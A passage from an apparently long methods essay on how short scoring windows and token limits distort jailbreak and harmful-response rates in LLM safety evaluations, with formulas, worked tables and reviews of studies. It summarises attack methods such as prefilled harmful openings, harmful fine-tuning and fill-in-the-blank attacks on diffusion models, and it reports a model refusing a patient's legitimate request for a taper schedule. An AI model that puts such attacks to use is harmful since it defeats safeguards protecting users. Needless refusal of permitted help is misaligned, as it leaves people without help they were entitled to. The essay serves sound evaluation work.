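Zhang and colleagues measured how far into a response such training still works. They gave each model the start of a harmful answer and looked for a refusal phrase in the next 50 tokens. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, models that refused almost every direct request refused less than 10% of the time after 25 tokens of harmful text. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly but was below 25% after 100 tokens. After 500 tokens, the standard Gemma-2-9B chat model refused between 0% and 1.3% of the time on four datasets, while a version trained with Qi and colleagues'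 method refused between 47% and 61% of the time.

These rates may be too low, because a phrase search over 50 tokens misses refusals that are worded unusually or come later. The comparison between the two Gemma versions is still informative, since the researchers applied the same search to both. After writing 500 tokens of a harmful answer, one version will almost certainly continue, while the other will often stop.

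The order of the training data may also matter. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained models on pairs of safe and unsafe responses, starting with pairs the model found easy to distinguish and then moving to harder ones. Between stages, they updated the reference model, a copy held fixed within each stage to limit how far training can move the new model. They report that this extended safety behaviour past the first few tokens. Across three model families, it lowered the harmful-response rate on unfamiliar prompts by 13.6 percentage points and the attack success rate by 16.5 points, compared with methods that used the same data and type of loss.

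It follows that a window which works for one model may fail for another, even if the two have the same architecture. None of these studies tested the transfer of a scoring window directly, but the reason can be put in a formula. Let $r$ be the truncated harmful-response rate. Let $a$ be the share of safe-looking openings whose full output is harmful, and $b$ the share of harmful-looking openings whose full output is safe. The truncation error is then

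$$\Delta_T = b\,r - a\,(1-r)$$

Training that makes a model more likely to stop partway through a harmful answer tends to raise $b$, so a short window will overstate the harm more than before. The error also depends on the truncated rate, even when $a$ and $b$ stay the same. With $a$ at 1% and $b$ at 20%, the score is about 0.6 percentage points too low for a model with a truncated rate of 2% and 11.6 points too high for a model with a truncated rate of 60%.

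Fine-tuning can move a model from one situation to the other quickly. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens. An evaluator who validated a window on the original model would need to check it again on the fine-tuned one.

### Late harm

The harm in the kettle response comes late. A judge that stops reading before the fake reviews marks the response safe, which lowers the measured rate of harmful responses.

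The prompt can make the opening a less reliable predictor of the verdict. One prompt format in *SafeStart* places the harmful request second in a list of three tasks. A model that answers in order finishes a harmless task first, so a window that ends there can't contain the harm. With this format, running all the experts for the first eight tokens of Qwen1.5-MoE's responses left the harmful-response rate 5.1 points above the original model's. The same intervention left no increase under the prompt that simply told the model not to refuse.

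A longer response has more room for harmful content after the opening. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT model to produce long harmful answers for their tests, and these averaged over 3,500 tokens. A 150-token window would cover about 4% of such an answer. Most models will not write that much in response to a harmful request, but a judge that sees only the opening cannot tell which ones did.

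### Late recovery and empty answers

Truncated scoring overstates the rate of harmful responses when a model starts to comply but recovers later in the output. For example, a user asks for a forged sick note, and the model writes "Sure, here is a note for your employer", followed by a date and a greeting. It then stops, explains that it can't write as a doctor, and suggests asking the clinic for a real certificate. A judge that sees only the first 20 tokens may well mark this response as harmful, although the full output contains nothing the user could hand in.

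Some safety systems are designed to produce this pattern. The method in *Any-Depth Alignment* can pause a response every 100 tokens, insert the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and let the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system returns the refusal and ends the response. Zhang and colleagues report that this brought Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate back above 95% when 500 tokens of harmful text were already in place. A 50-token scoring window would end before the system's first check.

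A refusal near the end does not always make the output safe. If the model has already given working instructions by token 100, the user has them, and *HarmBench*'s criteria would still count the output as harmful. Scoring only the short window would give the correct verdict in that case, while a judge that reads the full output but gives too much weight to the closing refusal would be wrong.

An output can also comply throughout and still contain nothing usable. A model asked how to get a rival café closed down might reply, "Of course! First, decide what you want to achieve. Next, gather the things you need. Then carry out your plan carefully." A judge that treats agreement as harm will mark the opening harmful, and if the full output is judged safe, this raises the harmful rate measured on truncated outputs. If the judge requires usable content, it will mark both the opening and the full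 output safe, so truncation causes no error.

If the window ends after "Of course! First," and the full answer goes on to give a detailed plan, the stricter judge will mark the opening safe and miss the harm. The same opening can therefore raise the measured rate under one judge and lower it under another.

Human labels in *SafeStart* show how often a compliant answer falls short of clear harm. Llama Guard, the automatic judge, marked 101 of the Qwen responses as turning from safe to harmful. Two annotators read all 101 pairs; one counted 59 as turning clearly harmful, and the other counted 62. Many of the rest were partial answers, most of which Llama Guard labels as harmful. The harmful-response rate rose by an estimated 18.4 points using Llama Guard's labels, 17.0 using human labels that counted partial compliance as harmful, and 13.6 using human labels that counted only clear harm.

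### Harm by omission

Some responses are harmful because of what they leave out. Suppose a user asks how to remove mould and limescale from a bathroom. The response recommends bleach for the mould and an acidic descaler for the limescale, gives directions for each, and at token 180 warns that the two must never be mixed because they release chlorine gas. A 150-token window cuts off the warning, so a judge that checks for it will mark a good answer as dangerous, which raises the measured rate of harmful responses.

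A judge that looks only for dangerous statements may miss harmful omissions when each instruction in a response is reasonable by itself. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scored medical answers separately for commission, or harm in what a response says, and omission, or harm in what it leaves out. Each of its 60 scenarios has a checklist of six to eight critical actions that a good answer should cover. Of the six models, GPT-5.2 had the lowest average commission score (0.09 on a scale from 0 to 3) but the second-highest average omission score (1.13 on a scale from 0 to 4).

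Gringras also counted the tokens before the first instruction a reader could act on. The median was 31 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 101 for Llama 4 Maverick. A 100-token window would therefore end before any usable instruction in about half of the Llama responses that had one. The average count also varied by subject, from 43 tokens for emergencies to 107 for medication and 116 for end-of-life care. Gringras did not score shortened responses, but these counts suggest that a fixed window would make some models and subjects look worse than others simply because their instructions come later.

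Truncated scoring could also distort the benchmark's main comparison. Many scenarios come in pairs, one from a patient and one from a doctor. In one pair, a patient whose psychiatrist has retired has ten days of alprazolam left and asks how to reduce the dose safely. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a schedule in all five scored responses, but gave one in all five responses to the psychiatrist in the paired version. Across the benchmark, instructions appeared after an average of 77 tokens for patients and 107 for doctors, perhaps because doctors first received a discussion of possible diagnoses. A short window would remove more of the useful content from the answers to doctors and could hide that they were more complete.

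Whether truncation changes an omission score also depends on the rubric. The benchmark's primary judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had to cap the omission score at 1 for any response that offered at least one concrete way forward. A second evaluation, by Claude Opus 4.6, used the checklist of critical actions. Among the responses that both had scored, it found some omission harm in 551, and the primary judge had given 477 of these a score of 0. Under the primary judge's rubric, a window that reaches the first useful step may determine most of the score. Scoring with the checklist requires the whole response, because any of the actions might come last.

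Even a high token limit can cut off relevant text. Gringras allowed 2,048 tokens, and four of the five alprazolam answers to the psychiatrist still stopped mid-sentence. GPT-5.2 returned no text in 86 of its 600 responses, and 85 of those had used the full 2,048 tokens. Gringras did not record why each response ended, so either the limit or a content filter could have caused the empty responses.

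Among the paired scenarios, all 73 blank responses were to doctors. In the smaller set evaluated with the checklist, 18 blanks reversed the result for GPT-5.2. Its answers to doctors appeared to omit more than its answers to patients, by 0.52 points, but when the blanks were excluded, its answers to patients omitted more, by 0.41 points. Each blank received the worst possible omission score, but a judge that looked only for harmful statements would have counted it as safe.

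## Measuring how much a shorter window changes the result

Truncation lowers the score of an output that turns harmful late and raises the score of one that recovers late, so an evaluator can't predict the net effect for a particular model and set of prompts. But the evaluator can easily measure it by scoring the same outputs both in full and cut short. The only extra cost is judging. At the prices used earlier, Haiku 5.5 judges 1,000 outputs for less than 10 cents, so judging them at six lengths costs roughly 50 cents.

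### The length sweep

The evaluator first generates each output once, with a token limit so high that few outputs reach it, and saves the tokens and the reason each output ended. Saving the tokens is safer than saving only the text, because tokenizing the text again may split it differently and shift the cutoff slightly.

The next step is to clip every saved output at several lengths, such as 50, 150, 300 and 600 tokens, and give each version to the same judge with the same instructions. If the instructions include a note that stopping mid-sentence is not a defect, that note should be included at every length, even for the full output. Otherwise, a difference in scores could come from the instructions rather than the window.

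An output that ends before the cut is the same in both versions, so the evaluator can judge it once and reuse the verdict. This saves money and prevents random variation in the judge from looking like an effect of length. It also limits how large the truncation error can be. If $s_T$ is the share of outputs longer than $T$ tokens, then

$$|\Delta_T| \le s_T$$

In the earlier cost example, 70% of the responses were 60-token refusals, so a 150-token window could not change the rate by more than 30 percentage points. If only 2% of a model's outputs exceed 1,000 tokens, a 1,000-token window cannot change the rate by more than 2 points.

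For longer outputs, the evaluator can check the judge's consistency by having it score the full versions twice. If its verdict changes on 6 of 1,000 identical texts, finding 6 changed verdicts when comparing two lengths is poor evidence that length matters.

Clipping saved outputs also avoids the small differences between separate runs. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on the template that formats the conversation, the rule for filtering tokens and the model's numerical precision. If two studies use different lengths and their rates differ by ten percentage points, details like these could explain the whole gap.

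### From changed verdicts to truncation error

Every output now has a truncated verdict and a full verdict. Let $n_{\text{both}}$ be the number of outputs that are harmful in both views, $n_{\text{trunc}}$ the number harmful only in the truncated view, and $n_{\text{full}}$ the number harmful only in the full view. With $N$ outputs in total, the two rates are

$$\mathrm{ASR}_T = \frac{n_{\text{both}} + n_{\text{trunc}}}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{full}} = \frac{n_{\text{both}} + n_{\text{full}}}{N}$$

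Subtracting the full rate from the truncated rate removes $n_{\text{both}}$:

$$\Delta_T = \frac{n_{\text{trunc}} - n_{\text{full}}}{N}$$

Truncation error is therefore the share of outputs scored as harmful only when truncated, minus the share scored as harmful only in full. This matches the earlier formula, $\Delta_T = b\,r - a\,(1-r)$, because $b\,r$ equals $n_{\text{trunc}}/N$ and $a\,(1-r)$ equals $n_{\text{full}}/N$.

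Suppose an evaluator gives 1,000 prompts to each of two models and scores the outputs both ways:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful in both views | 80 | 95 |
| Harmful only when truncated | 10 | 5 |
| Harmful only in full | 40 | 5 |
| Harmful in neither | 870 | 895 |
| Truncated rate | 9% | 10% |
| Full-output rate | 12% | 10% |
| Truncation error | −3 points | 0 points |

Model A ranks as safer on truncated outputs, with a harm rate of 9% against 10% for Model B. Scoring the full outputs reverses the ranking, because Model A's rate rises to 12% while Model B's stays at 10%. Model A produces more harmful content late in its outputs, and the short window misses most of it.

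Truncation would not have changed the ranking if it had affected both models equally. With an error of −3 points for each, Model B would have scored 7% and Model A 9%. A leaderboard with a fixed window can therefore rank models correctly if their truncation errors are similar, even if the errors are not small. Models that differ in output length, style or safety training may well have different errors.

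### Paired intervals

The two verdicts on each output come from the same text, and the uncertainty calculation should take that into account. The standard error of the truncation error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\Delta_T) = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\,n_{\text{trunc}} + n_{\text{full}} - \frac{(n_{\text{trunc}} - n_{\text{full}})^2}{N}}$$

The standard error of the difference is 0.70 percentage points for Model A, giving a 95% confidence interval of −4.4 to −1.6. For Model B it is 0.32 points, giving an interval of −0.6 to +0.6. If the evaluator had wrongly treated the truncated and full rates as coming from separate samples, Model A's interval would have been −5.7 to −0.3, and Model B's would have been more than four times as wide as it should be. The paired calculation is more precise because uncertainty about outputs with matching verdicts cancels out.

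In the example, the two models' full-output rates differ by 2 points. If their results are independent, the same arithmetic gives an interval from −0.7 to 4.7, so 1,000 prompts are too few to settle which model is safer. The truncation errors differ by 3 points, with an interval from 1.5 to 4.5, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that the short window favours Model A. If both models answered the same prompts, computing the differences prompt by prompt will usually narrow these intervals.

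The formula assumes one output per prompt. If there are several, the evaluator can estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws prompts at random with replacement, recalculates the result each time and measures the spread of the results. *The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety methods for diffusion language models, redrew the prompts 5,000 times and kept each prompt's three outputs together. Near-copies of a prompt should stay together too, since they tend to produce the same verdict.

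Missing verdicts can also distort a paired comparison. Yusuf and colleagues compared refusals on harmless prompts with and without one of their methods, using a judge that returned no usable label for some outputs. LLaDA's refusal rate was 20.7% without the method, from 603 labelled outputs, and 16.3% with it, from 710, a fall of 4.4 points. In the 593 pairs in which both outputs had labels, the fall was 5.9 points. A length sweep also needs to be restricted to outputs labelled at every length, because a judge may fail more often on very long texts or on fragments.

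### Reading the sweep

A sweep of Model A's outputs at four windows might give these results, with the 150-token row taken from the example above:

| Window (tokens) | Truncated rate | Harmful only when truncated | Harmful only in full | Truncation error in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.0% | 25 | 75 | −5.0 (−6.9 to −3.1) |
| 150 | 9.0% | 10 | 40 | −3.0 (−4.4 to −1.6) |
| 300 | 11.2% | 8 | 16 | −0.8 (−1.8 to +0.2) |
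| 600 | 11.9% | 3 | 4 | −0.1 (−0.6 to +0.4) |

The truncated rate rises steeply as the window lengthens, then levels off just below the full rate of 12%. A plot of this rate against window length should also show the number of changed verdicts, which falls more slowly than the gap between the two rates. At 300 tokens the net error is less than one percentage point, but 24 verdicts are still wrong. These errors may not matter for the overall rate, but they matter to someone who wants to study the harmful outputs or train a filter on them.

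When judging whether a window is long enough, it is better to check that the whole interval falls within a tolerance chosen before the sweep than to check whether the interval includes zero. With a tolerance of 1 point either way, the 600-token window passes and the 300-token window fails. An interval can include zero only because the sample is small. With 100 prompts instead of 1,000 and the same proportions, the interval at 150 tokens would run from −7.3 to +1.3, but the estimated error would still be 3 points.

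Such a standard is hard to meet with a small dataset, although comparing verdicts on the same prompts helps. Beyer and colleagues give the example of 75 successful attacks on 150 prompts, for which the 95% interval for the rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, or 8.3 points either side of the estimate. If 5% of the verdicts on those prompts changed between two windows, the interval for the truncation error would extend about 3.6 points either side.

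Even if no verdict changes in a sweep, a shorter window could still change some verdicts on similar prompts. When an event occurs in none of $N$ independent cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true frequency is about $3/N$. For Chao and colleagues' set of 100 harmful behaviours, that limit is about 3%.

### How the judge shapes the curve

When the evaluator clips saved outputs, the measured attack success rate can move in only one direction under some judges. One such judge searches all the text in the window for stock refusal phrases and counts an attack as successful if it finds none. A longer window can add refusal phrases but can't remove any, so the rate can only fall or stay the same as the window grows.

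If a judge looks only for harmful content, lengthening the window can only raise the measured rate of harmful responses or leave it unchanged, because the longer window still contains everything in the shorter one. A language model judge that assesses the whole response, including any warnings and later refusals, can change its verdict in either direction.

The kettle response contains no stock refusal phrase, so the phrase rule would count it as a successful attack at every length and show no effect from shortening the window. A content judge would mark it safe until the fake reviews begin, after about 150 tokens, so the two methods would disagree at 50 tokens but agree at 400.

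In the best-known published result, Mazeika and colleagues found in 2024 that the number of tokens a model generated could change its attack success rate by up to 30% under the phrase-matching judges of earlier work. They do not specify whether this means percentage points or a relative change. A 40% rate would fall to 10% in the first case and 28% in the second. Either change would be large enough to reorder many comparisons. The models decoded greedily, so each longer output began with the shorter one. If the judges searched the complete output, the shorter limits must therefore have given the higher rates.

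This is strong evidence against comparing phrase-matching scores at different lengths, but weaker evidence about current evaluations, many of which use better judges. Mazeika and colleagues replaced phrase matching with a trained classifier that they describe as less sensitive to length. They also fixed the limit at 512 tokens so that the rate could converge.

The 512-token window suited their classifier and the models of the time, but it may be too short for models that write longer answers. In *IatroBench*, for instance, some medical answers were still unfinished at 2,048 tokens. Repeating the sweep on a new model takes little work and shows whether the rate has levelled off by 512 tokens.

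A flat curve can also come from a judge that gives too little weight to late text. Mazeika and colleagues tested classifiers on outputs that begin with a refusal and then carry out the harmful request, alongside harmless paragraphs and answers to unrelated harmful requests. Many earlier classifiers did poorly on this set. A judge that treats every opening refusal as final will give the same verdict at 50 tokens and at 500, even if the output becomes harmful at token 200. An evaluator should therefore run the judge on a few known cases of late harm before trusting a flat curve.

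### Fixed lengths and full responses

JailbreakBench's software defaults to 150 tokens, less than a third of HarmBench's 512. Chao and colleagues print an example record for a request to write a phishing email, which lists 30 queries and 3,729 response tokens. If that token count covers all the queries, the responses averaged about 124 tokens, which leaves little room for harmful content to appear late in a response.

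The two benchmarks share some prompts, since Chao and colleagues took 27% of their behaviours from HarmBench and a related competition, but they use different judges as well as different windows. If a model scores 20% on one and 35% on the other, the difference may come from the window, the judge or the remaining prompts. Clipping HarmBench outputs to 150 tokens and scoring them again with HarmBench's own classifier would isolate the effect of the window.

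Beyer and colleagues note that researchers had still not settled on a standard length after HarmBench's finding. They recommend judging the full response because it is more realistic, but they did not run an experiment on length to support this. They also acknowledge that there are arguments for fixed lengths. One possible argument is fairness, since every model gets the same number of tokens in which to comply or refuse. But a fixed window assesses concise models more completely, because 150 tokens cover three quarters of a 200-token answer and only an eighth of a 1,200-token answer.

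The case for scoring full responses holds even if truncation errors are small. A shorter window gives a good estimate of the quantity that Beyer and colleagues want to measure if a sweep finds that the error is negligible. If the error is large, the two scores measure different things, and the full score describes what a user would receive.

### Running the model again at each limit

Some studies have rerun the model with different generation limits. *Output Length Effect on DeepSeek-R1's Safety in Forced Thinking* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers used limits of 256, 512 and about 8,000 tokens, and began each response with the marker that opens the reasoning so that the model could not skip the reasoning. The prompts came from a set of more than 100,000 covering many kinds of attack. A judge built by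 the researchers' own company, HydroX AI, scored each response from 0 (least safe) to 1 (safest).

Shorter responses tended to have lower safety scores overall, but the effect of length depended on the attack. Longer outputs scored as safer for ArtPrompt, which disguises words as pictures made of text characters, and for a group of attacks labelled "developer". For cipher and multilingual prompts, safety scores fell as outputs grew beyond 512 tokens.

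Li and colleagues suggest that longer responses let the model add disclaimers and correct itself, which would be a form of late recovery. For attacks where the responses became less safe, they suggest the cause was longer exposure to the attack or a failure of the safety mechanisms. Late harm is a simpler possible explanation. If the model spends its first few hundred tokens decoding or translating the request, a short limit may end the output before the harmful part begins.

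The design can't separate these explanations. The researchers sampled responses at a temperature of 0.6, so the model chose among likely tokens at random, and the 512-token output was not simply a longer version of the 256-token one. Differences between limits therefore include random variation. Clipping the 8,000-token outputs at 256 and 512 tokens would have removed this variation and shown where each verdict changed.

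It would also have helped with another of their findings. The share of tokens spent on reasoning fell as the limit rose, which Li and colleagues interpret as a shift from structured reasoning to direct answers. But truncation alone can produce this pattern, even if the model's style stays the same, because the reasoning comes first. A response with 400 tokens of reasoning followed by 600 tokens of answer is all reasoning under a limit of 256 tokens, 78% reasoning under a limit of 512, and 40% reasoning when complete.

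### When the limit changes the text

In diffusion language models, the generation limit can change even the opening words of an output. Mo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested limits of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens in *TrustLDM*, a benchmark for these models, with GPT-4o as the judge. When the models received only a harmful request, about 1% of the outputs were harmful at 128 or 256 tokens and about 14% at 1,024.

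The benchmark's main results use 256 tokens. At that length, none of the four models had a harmful-response rate above 3% on plain requests, and Mo and colleagues conclude that the models are well aligned in this setting. The result at 1,024 tokens suggests their conclusion depends partly on the length they chose.

Diffusion models can also fill in blanks that come before existing text. Mo and colleagues attacked them by following the blanks with text that described the harmful task as already complete. The harmful-response rate peaked at around 512 tokens, reaching 75% on one dataset with the longer version of the added text, and fell sharply at 1,024. When they also supplied an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is", the rate peaked at around 256 tokens.

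Mo and colleagues read the outputs and found that the rate of harmful answers fell at long lengths largely because the models had begun to repeat themselves or produce meaningless tokens, which the judge did not count as harmful. A lower rate of this kind is weak evidence of whether the model would refuse. Recording incoherent outputs separately in any sweep would let readers distinguish a fall in harmful answers from a fall in readable ones.

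Truncation error is the difference between judging part of an output and judging all of it, so the rise from 1% to 14% does not measure it. To measure truncation error at 256 tokens, an evaluator would generate a 1,024-token response, then judge both its first 256 tokens and the whole response. Those first 256 tokens could be quite different from the response the model writes when it has only 256 positions to fill. For diffusion models, the effects of generation limits and scoring windows therefore need separate experiments.

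### Two views of the same saved outputs

Yusuf and colleagues scored the same diffusion model outputs in two ways, but they divided the text by who wrote it rather than by its position. In one of the attacks they tested, the attacker writes part of the response and leaves blanks for the model to fill. They judged the complete response and, separately, only the parts the model generated. As in a length sweep, scoring the same saved outputs both ways prevents differences between runs from affecting the comparison.

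Their results on complete responses show how much the choice of judge can affect a comparison, even when both judges read the same text. They tested the model Dream with a version of the DiffuGuard defence that could also rewrite the attacker's text. The defence reduced the attack success rate from 82.0% to 33.3% according to HarmBench's classifier, but the share of unsafe responses rose from 80.7% to 84.0% according to Llama Guard.

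The defence also damaged the writing. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to another language model, rose from 11.4 to 537. HarmBench's classifier checks whether a response carries out a specified behaviour. Garbled text may fail that test but still contain enough dangerous material for Llama Guard to flag it. Length sweeps scored by these two judges could produce different curves for the same reason.

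Another of their comparisons comes closer to truncated scoring. They took three replies to each of 200 unsafe prompts and measured refusals in two ways, with a rule that matched stock refusal openings and with WildGuard, a classifier that judges the whole response. The table compares the unmodified models with the same models under a version of their own safety method, which steers the model away from unsafe text during generation.

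| Model | Refusal measure | Unmodified | With the method | Paired change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Opening phrases | 93.7% | 53.5% | −40.2 (−47.3 to −32.7) |
| LLaDA | WildGuard | 97.9% | 97.5% | −0.7 (−2.9 to +1.4) |
| Dream | Opening phrases | 98.8% | 69.5% | −29.3 (−35.8 to −23.0) |
| Dream | WildGuard | 99.5% | 91.5% | −8.0 (−11.5 to −5.0) |

On the unmodified LLaDA, the two measures differ by about 4 points, and an evaluator might reasonably have used only the check for opening phrases, which takes less computation. With the safety method, they differ by 44 points. The opening phrases suggest that the method removed much of the model's tendency to refuse, but WildGuard's labels show almost no change. Yusuf and colleagues conclude that a fall in stock opening phrases can exaggerate the fall in refusals.

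The phrase rule and WildGuard judge differently and read different amounts of each output, so the 44-point gap isn't due to truncation alone. The gap is still a reason for caution when using a shortcut checked on one model to compare that model with a modified version. If the modification changes the wording or timing of refusals, the shortcut will record a change in safety that did not happen.

### Why the findings differ

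*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) found that the average attack success rate across 15 models changed little between 256 and 4,096 tokens.

Starting the sweep at 256 tokens could explain part of the difference from studies that found large effects, because many of the changes described earlier happen sooner. The kettle response looks safe at 50 and 150 tokens, but the first fake reviews would appear before token 256. Every window from 256 to 4,096 tokens would therefore give the verdict "harmful", and the sweep would show no truncation error, even though a 150-token window gives the wrong verdict. Stable results above 256 tokens are encouraging for evaluators who use windows of that size, but they don't justify using shorter ones.

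At long windows, the curve must flatten once most outputs have ended. In the earlier cost example, the longest answers had 1,200 tokens, so clipping at 2,048 or 4,096 would change nothing. Reports of a sweep should therefore give the share of outputs that exceeded each window. Without it, readers can't tell whether the curve is flat because longer outputs kept the same verdicts or because hardly any outputs were longer.

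Averages can hide changes in individual models. If a window makes the rate 6 points too low for five models and 3 points too high for ten others, the average error across all 15 is zero, but comparisons between the two groups are off by 9 points. Averaging across prompts can hide changes too. Combining the attacks in Li and colleagues' study could produce a fairly flat curve if those that became safer with length offset those that became less safe. Separate curves for each model and type of attack would reveal these differences.

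The judge is another likely cause. Phrase matching, which produced the large shifts in HarmBench, reacts to any refusal phrase that enters the window. A language model that scores the substance of the response may give the same verdict whether or not the window includes such a phrase. Even modern judges can differ, though. Beyer and colleagues compared HarmBench's classifier with the judge from StrongREJECT, another safety benchmark, on more than five million outputs and found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. Differences of that size could easily exceed the effect of a few hundred extra tokens.

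The effect of a shorter window also depends on the type of model. The jump from 1% to 14% in *TrustLDM* came from diffusion models, which generate different text when the limit changes, so it is a poor guide to how clipping would affect results for an ordinary chat model. Stable results for chat models are also weak evidence that results for diffusion models would be stable.

These studies differ in their judges, prompts, models and starting lengths, so their results can't show which factor matters most. An evaluator can test several of these factors on one set of saved outputs. Judging 1,000 outputs at six lengths with both Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 would cost less than \$25 at the prices in the earlier example. If the two judges produce similar curves for every model and attack, the choice of judge probably matters little for that evaluation. If only one judge's curve levels off, the evaluator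 can read the outputs they disagree on to find out whether the later text is actually harmful.

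## Outputs that reach the answer late: reasoning traces and agent runs

A chat model starts its answer at the first token, so a 500-token limit gives the judge the first 500 tokens of the answer. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. If the trace is 900 tokens long, the same limit gives the judge 500 tokens of working and no answer. The evaluator then has to decide how to count an output without an answer, and this decision can change the harmful-response rate by tens of percentage points.

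*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, traces the problem to token limits that evaluators copy from models that don't reason. It recommends counting how many outputs ended at the limit. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows how abruptly this cut-off rate can change. At limits of 8, 16 and 64 tokens, every output hit the limit. At 256 tokens, 59.2% did and accuracy was 51.55%. At 512 tokens, 3.0% did and accuracy was 92.04%. Doubling the limit again raised accuracy by about one percentage point.

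The two figures at 256 tokens add up to more than 100%, so at least a tenth of the outputs hit the limit but still contained a correct answer. A cut-off rate therefore indicates that answers may be missing, but the evaluator still has to count how many are.

A low output limit can make a model look better in a safety test, because a missing answer contains nothing harmful. In a mathematics test, somebody is likely to investigate the limit, because missing answers score zero and make the model look worse.

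### Four ways to count a missing answer

Suppose an evaluator gives 1,000 prompts to each of two reasoning models and judges only the final answers. Model C finishes 700 answers, 84 of them harmful, and runs out of tokens before answering the other 300 prompts. Model D finishes 980 answers, 147 of them harmful, and runs out on the other 20. The evaluator then reruns the unanswered prompts with a much higher token limit. Both models finish all of them, and 90 of Model C's new answers and 3 of Model D's are harmful.

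| Treatment of outputs without an answer | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Count as safe | 8.4% | 14.7% |
| Count as harmful | 38.4% | 16.7% |
| Leave out as missing | 12.0% | 15.0% |
| Rerun with a higher limit | 17.4% | 15.0% |

Model C looks safer if the evaluator counts missing answers as safe or leaves them out, and less safe under the other two rules. Counting them as safe is reasonable only if users face the same limit, since they would then receive no answer either. Counting them as harmful gives an upper bound on the rate, which is of little use when 30% of the answers are missing.

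Leaving out unfinished outputs gives the right rate only if the missing answers would have been harmful as often as the finished ones. In the example, 30% of the missing answers were harmful, compared with 12% of the finished ones. Prompts that take a lot of reasoning may well differ from the rest. *GVS5H* (2026), a study of coding models, ran Qwen3.8-27B with a limit of 250,000 tokens and worked out what a limit of 128,000 would have cut off. The higher limit raised the score by 3.2 points, to 70.0%. Scoring only the runs that produced code gave 71.8%, which slightly overstated the model's ability.

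Benchmarks outside safety use different rules for cut-off responses. *Seeking in Space* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, scores a cut-off response as unanswered and leaves a model out of the ranking in any setting where such failures affect more than 15% of its responses. *ArgGYM* (2026), a test of logical argument, keeps every response in its headline score because producing a valid answer is part of the task. It also reports the success rate among answered cases, but only as a diagnostic. That reasoning works for a capability test, but a safety test that followed it would give a model credit for running out of tokens.

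Rerunning is the only one of the four rules that recovers missing answers. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), which tests reasoning about users' preferences, kept completed responses and retried unfinished ones as it raised the token limit from 2,048 to 3,072 and then 6,144. The final round completed 515 of 577 attempts. Of all 8,640 responses, 185 remained unfinished. The researchers counted these as failures and also reported an upper bound that counted them as correct. This choice could change the overall score by at most 2.1 points.

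With random sampling, rerunning only the unfinished outputs introduces a smaller bias toward short responses. If half of a model's responses to a prompt run past the limit, the evaluator keeps the short half and replaces the long half with new samples. Half of the new samples will be short, so only a quarter of the final collection is long. Evaluators who run the model themselves can avoid this by continuing each saved output from where it stopped. Others can regenerate every response to the affected prompts at the higher limit.

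Raising the token limit doesn't help when the model stops by itself before finishing its reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on examples without reasoning, then counted responses that never completed their reasoning. On chemistry questions, 41.8% of responses were incomplete in this way, and nearly all of these had reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. On school mathematics, 55.1% were incomplete, but only 0.4% of responses had reached the limit. The rest ended early and would be logged as normal endings, so an evaluator who checks only the stop reason would miss them.

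An output can also be empty because the model refused. In *GVS5H*, Claude Fable 5 returned no code in nine runs, and six of those were safety refusals. An evaluator who dropped every empty output from a safety test would throw away refusals along with failures.

### Cut-off rates differ between models

A shared token limit affects some models far more than others. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors, limited every model to 7,168 tokens per response. Gemini 2.5 Flash hit the limit on 12 to 13% of responses, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Gemini wrote two to three times as much for the same prompts and sometimes repeated a single character until it ran out of tokens. The researchers excluded a related Flash-Lite model from the main analysis because it hit the limit 19.2% of the time.

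Reasoning can widen the difference between truncated and full-output scores. In *Same question, different history* (2026), a study of how models answer historical questions in different languages, GLM-5.1 produced a complete answer only about 23% of the time and MiniMax-M2.7 about 80%. The researchers switched off reasoning for both models and raised the output limit for MiniMax, which brought the rates to about 95% and 99%. This was a sensible fix for their study, but switching off reasoning in a safety evaluation could change the result, because a model may refuse different requests when it doesn't reason first.

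Setting each model's token limit in proportion to the length it normally needs does not make the test fair either. *Broken Chains* (2026) tested this on competition mathematics. With 10% of their usual tokens, the OpenAI and DeepSeek models got nothing right, while Grok still scored 83%. An incomplete reasoning trace can also be worse than none. Gemini scored 17% when its reasoning stopped early and 67% when it did not reason at all.

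Training can change how often the same model's responses are cut off. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 simple games and tested it on reasoning problems unrelated to safety. The share of responses that hit the 32,000-token limit fell from 22.55% to 6.54%, and the average response shrank from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. Accuracy rose from 56.04% to 63.48%.

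A safety test run before and after such training could show a change in harmfulness when there was none. Suppose 20% of the model's finished answers are harmful both times, and the evaluator counts every cut-off response as safe. The measured harmful-response rate would rise from 15.5% to 18.7% because the trained model finishes more answers.

The token limit also affected which training method looked best. Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared training on games with training on mathematics problems. The mathematics version was more accurate at limits of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, the difference was inconclusive at 16,000, and the games version led by 1.19 points at 32,000. Each limit used a separate sampling run, so some of the variation is random, but the intervals at 32,000 tokens exclude a tie.

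### Scoring the reasoning, the answer or both

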